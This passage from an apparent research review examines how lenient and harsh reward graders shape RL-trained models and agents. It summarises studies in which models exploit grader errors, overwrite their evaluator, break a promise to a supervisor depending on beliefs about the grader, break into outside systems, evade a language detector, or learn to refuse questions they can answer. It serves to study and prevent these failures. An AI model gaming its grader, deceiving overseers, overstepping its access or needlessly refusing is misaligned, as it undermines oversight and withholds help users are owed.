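The Qwen model started at 20.6%. It reached 85.6% when trained with a correct grader and fell to 0.6% in a separate run with the "python" error. The faulty grader therefore prevented that improvement and removed nearly all the ability the model started with.

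The model with the "Certainly" error improved to 64.3%, but some of this gain may have come from training making its outputs less random. The untrained model already scores 53.3% when its outputs are sampled with less randomness.

The grader rewarded both words equally, so the difference must come from what the model did to produce them. With "Certainly", it put the word at the start of its answer and then worked through the sum as before. With "python", it wrote something like a Python program and then made up the program's output. The model learned the rewarded word along with the way of working that usually comes with it.

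When the grader accepted answers close to the right one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about the fiftieth update. Almost every attempt in a group then got the same label, which left the model little to learn from and caused the plateaus.

### What decides between a plateau and a collapse

To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

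Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger $t$, and $A^*_i$ is the advantage that output $i$ would get from a correct grader. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are right more often than the rest. The value therefore measures how strongly the trigger correlates with real success, not the reward for including the trigger, which was the same for every trigger.

They tested it on 51 three-word phrases, training one model per phrase. Before training, OLMo already used each phrase in 5% to 15% of its outputs. The conditional advantage and how often the phrase appeared before training together largely explained the results.

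| Phrase | Outputs with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | True success after training | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the prompt instead of answering |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To answer correctly without the phrase |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | To use the phrase at each addition |
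| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | To use the phrase in correct working |

A phrase that appears mostly in wrong answers leads to collapse if it is common. If it is rarer, it tends to die out, because the model also earns reward for right answers, which seldom contain it. A phrase that appears mostly in right answers spreads with them even if it starts out rare, and the model then plateaus.

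Gupta and Joshi summarise this result as the conditional advantage multiplied by the starting frequency, but the results for the four phrases do not follow this product. In the order of the table, the products are about −0.017, −0.008, +0.033 and +0.011. The second phrase has the best result, although its product is neither the highest nor the lowest. A developer would have to look at the two properties separately.

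So rarity protects the agent only from triggers that conflict with success, and nobody knows how rare those triggers must be. In this example, a rate of 5.9% was harmless and 12.8% was disastrous, but those figures come from one model and one task.

Another experiment shows more directly that a grader's error rate at the start of training is a poor guide to how good the trained model will be. Egashira and colleagues took the grader that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer and made it accept them on only one side. The new grader made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but the models trained with it were worse, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that accepting errors on only one side systematically pushes the model towards answers that are too high or too low.

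Some triggers had little or no effect:

- An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training, so the error did nothing and the model learned normally.
- When the grader accepted outputs with "python" only half the time, the model did not exploit the error and learned almost as well as with a correct grader.
- When the grader accepted wrong answers of a certain length, most models were only delayed, because length is harder to control than a word. Models exploited the error more when the accepted range was wide or close to the length they would have used anyway.

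The half-time trigger fits the idea of a race between cheating and learning. A trigger with an average reward of 0.5 yields more than honest work at the start, when the model succeeds about 20% of the time, but less once honest success passes 50%. With an average reward of 0.8, Qwen first headed towards collapse and began to recover after about a hundred updates. A trigger that always earns full reward is never worse than honest work, so training does not push the model to give it up.

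The same grading error can also harm some agents more than others. When the grader accepted near misses, the untuned models plateaued, but the instruction-tuned model collapsed at nearly every tolerance tested. Egashira and colleagues think this is because that model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them taught it nothing useful.

The main pattern held across three random seeds, two other training methods and a 32-billion-parameter model. But the models only gave single answers to sums, and the researchers chose the errors, so the study shows what an exploitable error can do but not how common such errors are in real graders of agents.

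### Occasional access to a trusted check

A developer who can't apply a trusted check to every run might use one now and then. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the faulty grader and the exact check during training. For the errors that caused plateaus, using the exact check in one update out of ten was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For the "python" error, the same schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the exact check in every second update.

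In most cases the model kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty grader then accepted everything, so its advantages were zero and the model learned only from the updates that used the exact check. The remedy therefore works more by making the lenient grader irrelevant than by correcting it. The developer still spends compute on the other updates, and the trained agent still produces the trigger.

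For agents, the trusted check may be too slow. At the pace of OSReward's human labelling, checking the 256 runs in a single update would take about 200 hours. Alternating is more realistic where a reliable program can check some of the tasks.

### Lenient judges in training

Real judges have exploitable errors too. Text with no content can fool them, and Gupta and Joshi report that models in training have learned to exploit this. They also describe an experiment in which researchers gave judges eight known biases. Models learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 updates, and took longer to find biases less related to the task. A short trial run could therefore miss an error that a longer run would reveal.

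The problem persists when judges use rubrics. In another study in the survey, a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. Early in training, 39% of the criteria it newly credited to the model were credited wrongly, and this share grew to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

There is much less evidence about agents that act over many steps. In *GSAR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a lenient judge with a more accurate one when training phone agents. Their judge, also called GSAR, receives the agent's actions and a screenshot of the finished task with the important elements marked. StepCritic, an earlier judge, receives the actions but no picture of the finished task. When both used the same underlying model, GSAR was right on 92.1% of more than 300 test runs and StepCritic on 76.8%. StepCritic rejected few successes but accepted many failures.

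StepCritic gave overly optimistic rewards during training, and the agents trained on them did worse than those trained with GSAR. The arithmetic experiments would lead us to expect this combination of high reward and poor performance. But StepCritic was also less accurate overall, so the result does not show that leniency in particular did the harm. Separating the two effects would require training a third agent with a judge that is as accurate as StepCritic but errs toward harshness.

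The test also provides little evidence about new tasks. GSAR raised one agent's success by 23.2 points on the 43 tasks used in training, but by only 8.1 points on the full set of 86. If both figures are percentage points, that agent got about 7 points worse on the other 43 tasks.

In this setup, the judge can check after every action whether the task is complete, instead of once at the end, so a lenient judge has many chances to accept a failed run. If it had an independent 2% chance of wrongly declaring the task complete at each step, it would accept about 45% of failed 30-step runs (1 − 0.98³⁰).

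### Do false positives also reward good steps?

Agents should arguably tolerate false positives better than models that give a single answer. A failed run of 50 steps may contain 45 good ones, such as opening the right application and finding the right page. Rewarding the run reinforces those steps too, and the benefit could outweigh the harm from reinforcing the few bad ones. The desktop agents that improved under Sumyk and Kosovan's inaccurate judge are consistent with this argument.

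GRPO compares runs with one another, so a false positive reinforces a good step only if the accepted failures contain that step more often than the rejected runs do. Counting the good steps in a failed run is therefore not enough to tell whether rewarding it helps.

Suppose an agent has to write a note and save it. In a group of eight runs, four never find the notes application, three write the note but leave without saving it, and one completes the task. A lenient judge accepts the three unsaved notes. The table shows the total advantage each behaviour receives across the group.

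| Behaviour | Correct labels | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the application and writing the note (four runs) | +1.51 | +4.00 |
| Saving the note (one run) | +2.65 | +1.00 |
| Leaving without saving (three runs) | −1.13 | +3.00 |
| Never finding the application (four runs) | −1.51 | −4.00 |

The argument holds for the first row, where the lenient judge teaches the agent to find the application and write the note more than twice as strongly as correct labels do. But the judge also encourages leaving without saving, and more strongly than it encourages saving.

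Now suppose the agent has learned to write the note every time but saves it in two of eight runs. The lenient judge accepts all eight, so the agent learns nothing from them, whereas correct labels would reinforce saving the note.

So the argument holds early in training, when the agent mainly struggles to get close to the goal and the judge accepts only runs that get close. The false positives then act as partial credit. The argument stops holding when most runs come close and the remaining failures are the ones the judge overlooks. The arithmetic results are consistent with this. Accepting near misses raised Qwen's score from 20.6% to 69.2%, well short of the 85.6% it reached with correct labels.

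The argument also assumes that the bad steps differ from run to run. If one accepted run fails because of a mistyped date and another because of a wrong button, the unearned credit spreads over many mistakes, while the good steps the runs share get credit each time. But a bad step that appears in every accepted failure also gets credit each time.

Lenient grading does the most harm when a bad step causes the judge to pass a failed run. If a judge passes failed runs because they end with a confident claim of success, training reinforces that claim along with the runs' good steps, and the same claim can get failed runs passed on every task. The "python" error was of this kind.

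A bad step may also do harm outside training. If an agent wrongly deletes a file in an accepted run, 45 good steps do not make up for it.

### Leaky tests that models did not exploit

Some lenient graders do little damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a public set of short programming tasks whose original tests accept many faulty programs. Each task has about three original tests, and a later project added about 105 more to each. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of the tasks with GRPO, using the original tests as the reward in one condition and only the added tests in the other. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds and the 400 updates.

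The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. On held-out tasks scored with the added tests, models trained with the original tests did only 0.20 points worse. The 90% interval runs from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse, within the 1.5-point limit Zhang set in advance.

False positives were much more common on the tasks that a check before training had flagged as leaky, where 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the added tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The overall share of false positives among rewarded programs stayed about the same during training, at 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last. It also did not grow in two other small models, a DeepSeek model and a Llama model.

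The faulty programs shared no trick for passing the tests. On the task that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed faulty programs were different. Untrained models produced the same kinds of wrong output, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the models to seek them out. A program that wrongly passes the tests for one task is also of no use on another.

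If a model can tamper with the grader, one trick can work on every task. Gupta and Joshi cite the case of Phi-4-mini, a small model that learned to overwrite its evaluator. It cheated in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

Zhang's result is less reassuring than it looks because the models improved by only about two points on the held-out tasks, whichever tests they trained on. That left little improvement for leaky tests to reduce, and the data cannot exclude a loss of 0.74 points, which would be about a third of it.

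The added tests were also sometimes wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the added ones, and confirmed that 47.6% were incorrect. The others failed for reasons such as faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. Some of the extra reward from the original tests was therefore deserved, and the experiment compares a lenient grader with one that is sometimes too harsh.

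Zhang then trained the other two models for 800 updates, and the share of groups in which every rewarded program was a false positive still did not grow. The test was sensitive enough to detect a modest rise for the DeepSeek model, but for the Llama model it would have missed a rise of about four percentage points nearly two times out of three. All three models were small, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable one might find a trick that they could not.

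### What rewarded cheating teaches more broadly

A model that earns rewards by cheating may also learn something more general about graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking. Reward hacking means using a trick to get reward, and a model can do it out of habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests. Reward-seeking means acting on a belief about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

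Because of this, ordinary tests can't easily tell a reward-seeking model from one that does what its developers want. Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on different invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The more the copies' behavior differs in the direction the grader rewards, the more reward-seeking the model is.

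They applied this to OpenAI's o3 at several stages of a training run meant to improve its abilities, which included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with figures from the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
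|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the late stage, the model's honesty depended largely on what it expected the grader to reward. However, the study did not test lenient grading, and it does not show that wrong labels caused the change. A model could learn to follow its grader even if every label were right.

More direct evidence about cheating comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. Højmark and colleagues used a harmless preference about coding style. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, training on reward hacking raised the gap in favour of the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points. The training had much less effect on the other model, Kimi K2.5, which had also picked up hacking less strongly.

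If this holds more widely, it weakens one of the protections in the arithmetic experiments. Those models had to produce a trigger by chance before training could reinforce it, so a trigger they never wrote was harmless. A model that reasons about what its grader rewards might work out the trigger without having to stumble on it.

Rewarded cheating may also lead to worse behaviour than cheating on tests. In 2026, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic described a controlled study of this using Hacker-Opus, a model they had trained to reward hack. The version they started from never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, so they consider reward hacking a plausible cause of several incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests.

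That is an inference from one trained model to others with different training, and cheating does not always spread this way. Models can learn to cheat often on coding tasks and still show almost no misbehaviour in tests of their wider character.

In its September 2026 assessment of the incidents, Anthropic says its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. It is now fixing or removing training environments that reward misbehaviour, and expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

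## Harsh graders: when successful runs are rejected

A grader that is harsh but never lenient rejects some successful runs and accepts no failed ones. Every reward then goes to a real success, so the agent can't earn reward by learning to fail in some particular way, as it can with a lenient grader. But harsh grading still discourages correct behaviour, leaves the agent nothing to learn from on some tasks, and can lead it to give up whole kinds of task that it is able to do.

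### How wrong rejections change the updates

The discouragement from rejecting successful runs matters most once the agent is good at a task. If all eight runs in a group succeed, correct labels would leave the agent unchanged. If the grader rejects one of them, that run gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each, so the update mainly pushes the agent away from one correct way of doing the task. Random rejections mostly cancel out over many groups, but rejecting runs with a certain feature, such as leaving the final page after finishing, trains the agent to avoid that feature.

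On tasks the agent rarely completes, the main harm from a harsh grader is lost training signal. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$ and the grader rejects a share $b$ of the successes, a group of eight runs contains no accepted run with probability $(1-p(1-b))^8$, and the agent learns nothing from that group.

| Runs that truly succeed | No successes rejected | 25% rejected | 50% rejected |
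|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 74% | 82% |
| 20% | 17% | 27% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 2% | 10% |

These figures assume that the grader's mistakes are independent, whereas a wrong answer key can reject every correct run at its task.

An agent gives up a kind of task when something else earns more reward than trying. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$ and the grader rejects a fraction $b$ of its successes, trying earns $p(1-b)$ on average. If declining the task earns a reward of $c$, declining earns more whenever $p(1-b) < c$. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and can earn 0.5 by declining, that happens once the grader rejects more than 44% of its successes. If declining earns no reward, it is never better than trying.

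### Correct answers that a rule rejects

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how many of the answers rejected by a common rule-based mathematics checker were in fact correct. A model wrote four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems, and the checker rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models regraded these, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) to be correct. A manual check of 200 of the 87,000 found one mistake. The most common causes of the wrong rejections were words in the answer or the answer key, formatting, and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

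The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the false-negative rate. The checker accepted most of the model's answers, which numbered about a million, so it rejected only about 10% of the correct ones. When a model is usually right, even a modest false-negative rate makes many of the rejections wrong.

The loss is larger when training on hard problems. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 5,000 hard problems, sampling eight answers for each. Early in training, the checker found no correct answer for 50% of the problems, while the language-model graders found none for 35%. Qwen had therefore solved 15% of the problems at least once and learned nothing from them. The gap narrowed later in training.

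Their remedy, also called TinyV, is a second grader that sees only the answers the rule has rejected. It is a small language model of 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 159,000 examples to recognise correct answers among the rejections. If the rule has a false-positive rate of $a_1$ and a false-negative rate of $b_1$, and the second grader has rates $a_2$ and $b_2$ on the answers it sees, the combined rates are

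$$a = a_1 + (1-a_1)\,a_2, \qquad b = b_1 b_2$$

For example, suppose a rule rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. Adding a second grader that accepts 90% of the rejected correct answers, but also 5% of the wrong ones, cuts the false-negative rate from 20% to 2% and raises the false-positive rate from 0% to 5%. Because the second grader runs only after a rejection, TinyV added just 6% overhead to training.

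This arrangement can only make grading more lenient. Every wrong answer the rule rejects goes on to the second grader, so the rule does not protect against that grader's false positives. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues do not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B scored after training with each arrangement.

| Test | Rule alone | Rule and TinyV | Difference in points |
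|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% | +10.04 |
| MATH | 72.40% | 73.40% | +1.00 |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% | −1.21 |
| Olympiad | 31.65% | 32.40% | +0.75 |
| Average | 51.82% | 54.46% | +2.64 |

Nearly all of the average gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to check. On the other three tests, the average gain is only 0.2 points. Those tests may understate the benefit, because Xu and colleagues scored them with the same rule-based checker, which can reject correct answers from either model. They scored HardVerify-Math with a language model. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 2.8 points on average and 4.8 on AMC. But every training problem was one where the checker was known to reject correct answers, so a developer should expect smaller gains from an ordinary training set.

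Qwen2.5-7B averaged 49.18% after training on 5,000 problems that are easy to check, and 53.01% after training on HardVerify-Math. The two training sets differ in other ways too, but this result does not support simply dropping tasks that a rule-based grader handles badly.

### Coding tasks with unstated requirements

Coding agents can lose even more signal. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-Gym, a set of tasks in which an agent tries to fix a software fault from a description, and hidden tests decide the reward. When a test looked too strict, they had language models write a different fix that followed the description, then ran the test on it. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected such a fix. One test relied on a private function that was not in the description, so a correct fix without that function failed.

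These faults were most common on the tasks that looked hardest. In a training set of 512 tasks, 74% of those the untrained model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. When Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to the descriptions of faulty tasks, the model solved them in an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts. In one case, a single added sentence raised its successes from none to seven. Without such a correction, a developer would normally assume that a task with no successes was too difficult.

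The never-solved tasks used compute but had little effect on the agent, because almost none of their runs were accepted. Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved had more effect, making up about a fifth of the groups from which the agent learned anything. On these tasks, the reward accepts some correct fixes and rejects others based on details the agent could not know, so training favours the fixes that match by luck.

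This explains why a common precaution, dropping the tasks that the model never solves, did not help. Agents trained on the filtered set scored no higher on average than agents trained on the original one. Agents trained on audited tasks did better, by 2.4 and 2.7 points on two held-out sets, averaged over three training runs. The two training sets were the same size and about equally difficult. The comparison is valuable because it involves real grading errors and agents that act over many steps. However, the audit mostly replaced faulty tasks, and only 42 tasks in the audited set had repaired descriptions, so other differences between the tasks could account for part of the gain.

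Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, also repaired task descriptions instead of tests, rewriting 1,233 of them to state behaviour that the tests required but the original text left out. Their agents improved after training on the cleaned collection, but the cleaning also removed tasks with lenient tests, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from fixing harsh grading.

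Attempts to fix lenient tests can create harsh ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that added tests to 500 coding tasks to catch faulty fixes. On 53 of the tasks, the new tests depended on particular behaviour of the reference fix, and the developers had to revise or remove them.

### Strict rubrics for web agents

For web agents, harshness can come from the rubric. In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) built a training set of nearly 300,000 tasks on real websites. GPT-4o wrote each task's rubric as a list of facts, and a run earns a reward only if the judge finds every item satisfied. This rule makes grading harsher on harder tasks, which have more items. If the judge wrongly rejects each satisfied item with an independent probability of 5%, it accepts 95% of successful runs on a task with one item, 81% with four items and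 63% with nine. One of the paper's example tasks, which asks for a concert by a prizewinning pianist and several details about it, has nine items.

Bai and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 80 runs across difficulty levels. Giving the judge the rubric raised accuracy and precision for all three models they tested. It lowered recall for two of them, most for GPT-4o, because some rubrics were too strict. The judge had accepted nearly half of the 80 runs, so the recall figures are probably based on a few dozen successes, and changing a handful of verdicts could shift them by several points.

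They argue that the trade is good for training because, although the agent loses some successful runs, those it learns from are more reliable, which helps stop errors from building up over long tasks. Wrong rejections also do less harm with their training method than they would with GRPO, because the method makes the agent more likely to repeat accepted runs and ignores rejected ones. A wrongly rejected run wastes the effort of collecting it but does not make the agent less likely to repeat the behaviour in it. But if the rubrics for some kind of task are always too strict, the agent never gets an example of that kind to learn from.

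The trained agent's success rate rose from 26.2% to 42.9% on websites it had not seen in training. Bai and colleagues do not report results for an agent trained without the rubrics, so the gain does not show whether the stricter grading helped. In the supplement to *WebGym*, they suggest using rubrics as guidance rather than strict requirements, and training a judge to consider the rubric and the instruction together.

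### Learning around a strict check

An agent can often avoid systematic rejections by changing whatever triggers them. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, models stopped using a notation that the grader always rejected and became about as accurate as models trained with a correct grader. When the grader rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that misled the language detector. Both models still learned the arithmetic, but an English-speaking user would not want either kind of answer.

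An agent that adapts to a harsh judge still has to succeed to earn a reward, so its true success doesn't fall. Adapting can only harm qualities that the reward doesn't measure. If a judge rejects runs that don't end on a confirmation page, the agent might learn to end its runs there, which is harmless and may even help the user. But if a judge rejects runs in which the agent asks a question or admits that it couldn't verify something, the agent might learn not to do those things, which would make it less trustworthy without lowering its measured success.

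The agent also needs an acceptable alternative that it already produces occasionally. If the grader rejects everything in some area, the agent has no such alternative and stops improving there.

### Giving up a kind of question

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) show how a few wrong rejections can make a model stop answering a whole category of questions. In 814 training runs, they taught two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions from memory or reply "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

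With its default settings, a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B accepted so many wrong answers that the models learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance made the judges stricter by raising the probability of correctness required to accept an answer. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted 35% of the untrained model's answers and rejected answers it rated 96% likely to be right.

Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. Yue and Vance then tested Llama on capitals that were not in the training set. It refused 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known before training, but only 1% of the present-day capitals. When they prevented it from saying "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused, so training had made it refuse these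 questions while leaving its knowledge almost intact.

To test whether the 12 verdicts caused the refusals, the experiment used graders that differed only in those verdicts. The table shows the share of known capitals of former states that each model refused to name after training, on questions outside the training set.

| Grader's overall strictness | Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Refused by Llama | Refused by Qwen |
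|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts as many answers as the answer key | 0 | 5% | not tested |
| Accepts as many answers as the answer key | 12 | 90% | not tested |
| Accepts 35% of answers | 0 | 31% | 15% |
| Accepts 35% of answers | 4 | 85% | 41% |
| Accepts 35% of answers | 8 | 91% | 81% |
| Accepts 35% of answers | 12 | 97% | 76% |

Twelve verdicts among 750 questions moved Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%, which is strong evidence of a causal effect. At the stricter setting, Llama refused 31% of the questions about capitals even when the grader accepted all 12 answers, so part of the loss came from strictness in general.

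The reward for abstaining helps to explain why so few rejections are enough. Llama answered 12 of the 17 former-state questions correctly, so a grader that rejects four of those answers accepts about 8 of 17, just under half. A model that treats the category as a whole then gets more reward by refusing it. When a judge rejected only some of the correct answers in a category, the models did tend to refuse either nearly all of its questions or nearly none. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states, and the model it trained refused 89% and 5%, respectively.

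The loss was hard to see in overall averages. In the first two rows of the table, Llama abstained on 6% to 8% of ordinary new questions whether the grader accepted or rejected the 12 answers. Its true reward in the two cases was 74.1 and 71.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. With real judges at the strictest setting, models declined to answer 25.5 of every 100 new questions despite knowing the answer. The figure was 26.6 for models that were trained with random rejections and abstained equally often. The judges changed which questions the models refused but hardly affected how many.

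A jury did not help, because when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually did too. A majority vote of five judges, set to the same strictness, rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers. The models trained on its verdicts refused to name 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they knew.

The effect extended beyond capitals to questions of the form "In what country is X?" Llama models trained by strict judges refused to answer 83% of the questions that the untrained model had answered confidently and correctly. Models trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with an answer key refused 3%.

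Verdicts on individual answers had much less effect on new questions. When a grader rewarded a wrong answer, the model tended to memorise it for that question alone. Even training with graders that had the right answers corrected only about one in a hundred answers on new questions. A grader's mistakes therefore spread to similar questions mainly when they follow a pattern that the model can recognise from a question's wording.

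A harsh answer key can make a model refuse to answer more generally. On NQ-open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, the key rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers, spread over all kinds of questions. After training, Llama abstained on 70% of new questions and scored slightly lower than before. In four of six runs, Qwen answered "I don't know" to everything. When Yue and Vance made the models from those four runs answer, they were right on only 4% of questions, compared with 26% before training, so here the models had lost knowledge as well as willingness to answer.

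Yue and Vance also tried a grader with no outside knowledge. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the answer key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Across six combinations of model and question set, this grader did about as well on average as the real answer key, and the models refused only 9% to 11% of questions about former-state capitals they knew. It did worse in one combination, where the model was often confidently wrong. The method would be hard to apply to agents, since two runs can succeed in different ways and may have no short answer to compare.

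### Would agents give up tasks in the same way?

An agent usually earns nothing by declining a task, so even a very harsh grader gives it no reason to prefer declining. The agent learns little from tasks graded this harshly. That can change if the grader rewards an agent for reporting that a task is impossible, as process scores do when a site blocks the agent or an item is out of stock. If such a grader accepts these reports too easily and rejects real successes at the same kind of task, the agent may learn to report obstacles that it could have overcome.

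Yue and Vance's judges had to decide from memory whether an answer was right, while an agent's judge usually has screenshots or files to examine. This evidence may prevent some doubts about a whole category of tasks, but gaps in it can create others, for example if a judge rejects changes to settings because no screenshot shows the new value. An agent could recognise such a category from the instruction, just as Llama could recognise a question about a former state.

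Yue and Vance studied only short answers, and a penalty kept their models close to the starting point. One experiment tried another kind of task, in which models learn when to refuse requests, but the judges' rejections were not concentrated in particular categories, so it could not show whether the effect carries over. Nobody has shown that the effect occurs in agents, but Yue and Vance's results are a good reason to look for it by comparing success on different kinds of task instead of relying on an average.

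### When only cheating earns a reward

Agents are most likely to learn to cheat when honest work earns little reward, so a harsh check could also encourage cheating. If the check rejects every honest solution, only runs that cheat their way past it earn a reward. A less harsh check has a weaker effect in the same direction. For example, rejecting half of the honest successes halves the average reward for honest work and leaves the reward for cheating unchanged.

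Some evidence for this comes from *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026), the study in which Phi-4-mini learned to overwrite its evaluator while training on programming problems. Phi-4-mini and a second small model first tried to cheat and failed, then turned to honest solutions, and later cheated successfully. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, both models returned to cheating sooner. Easier problems kept one model honest throughout, but the other still returned to cheating.

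The limit on correct solutions resembles harsh grading, because both withhold credit for honest work. However, Wu and Tang did not label the extra solutions as failures, which would also have discouraged the agent from producing them. The experiment supports the link between cheating and scarce reward for honest work, but does not measure how many false negatives it takes to cause a problem.

Developers use impossible tasks to measure cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so any model that passes has cheated. A training set with faulty tests can contain similar tasks by accident, and training then rewards the model for passing them.

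Harsh tests can teach an agent to cheat only if it can find a way to do so. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the agents could not see the hidden tests, and the faulty tasks that the untrained model never solved almost always stayed unsolved during training. Harsh tests wasted the attempts on those tasks but did not lead the agents to cheat. A more capable agent, or one with access to the tests, might find a way to cheat, so developers have an extra reason to remove tasks that no honest solution can pass.

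## How strict a grader should be

Many graders score a run, for example by the share of the task's requirements it met or the number of judges that voted for it, and label it a success if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the grader stricter, which removes some false positives but adds some false negatives. How the developer should trade off these errors depends partly on how often the agent succeeds.

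Wang and colleagues varied the threshold for accepting a run in two ways. One of their six judging methods splits a task into required states, such as "the note exists", and normally accepts a run only if it reached all of them. They relaxed this requirement, and they also counted how many of the six methods accepted each run. The error rates in the table follow from the published precision and recall and the runs' 52.8% success rate.

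| Rule for accepting a run | Model | False positives | False negatives | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All required states | GPT-5-mini | 6% | 36% | 0.58 |
| At least 80% of required states | GPT-5-mini | 15% | 23% | 0.63 |
| Three of six methods | GPT-5-mini | 12% | 7% | 0.82 |
| Five of six methods | GPT-5-mini | 4% | 33% | 0.64 |
| Three of six methods | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 27% | 3% | 0.70 |
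| Five of six methods | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 15% | 12% | 0.73 |

Going from three votes to five lowers J sharply with GPT-5-mini but raises it slightly with the Qwen model, whose judges are already lenient. So the same rule can be too strict for one model and about right for another.

A judge's stated confidence is a poor score for this purpose. Wang and colleagues' simplest judge rated its confidence "high" for 95% to 100% of its verdicts, depending on the model, and never "low".

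### Precision or J

Some developers put precision first. *ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) trained desktop and phone agents on a vision-language model's verdicts and found that false positives did more harm than false negatives. The paper suggests that a rewarded run guides the agent more specifically than a rejected one, because it gives the agent something to imitate. *CUARewardBench* adds that developers can make up for rejected successes by running more attempts, but more attempts do not correct an unreliable reward. The risk that agents will exploit a grader's errors also favours precision.

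The case for maximising J, which counts both error rates equally, is that GRPO also trains on rejected runs, so wrongly rejecting a successful run can train the agent away from what worked as well as wasting the attempt. Yue and Vance found that very strict judges can also make a model refuse a whole category of questions.

In the theory of random errors, the speed of learning depends on the advantage gap, J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Two graders with the same J can therefore train an agent at different speeds, and precision alone doesn't determine the speed either.

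### The same J at different success rates

The table compares a harsh grader, which has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 30%, to a lenient grader with the two rates swapped. Both have a J of 0.6.

| Runs that truly succeed | Advantage gap, harsh grader | Advantage gap, lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.78 | 1.28 |
| 50% | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 95% | 1.28 | 1.78 |

The lenient grader's many false positives raise σ when 95% of runs fail, and the harsh grader's many false negatives raise it when 95% succeed. In both cases, the higher σ shrinks the credit for real successes.

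At a low success rate, the difference is large enough to outweigh a lower J. If 5% of runs succeed, a grader that accepts 10% of failures could reject 48% of successes and still match the lenient grader's gap, even though its J would be only 0.42.

These figures ignore the effect of small groups. At a 5% success rate, the harsh grader rejects every run in 33% of groups of eight, compared with 4% for the lenient grader, and the agent learns nothing from those groups. Averaged over all possible groups of eight, the gap is 1.35 for the harsh grader and 1.16 for the lenient one, so the harsh grader still has the larger gap, but its advantage is smaller.

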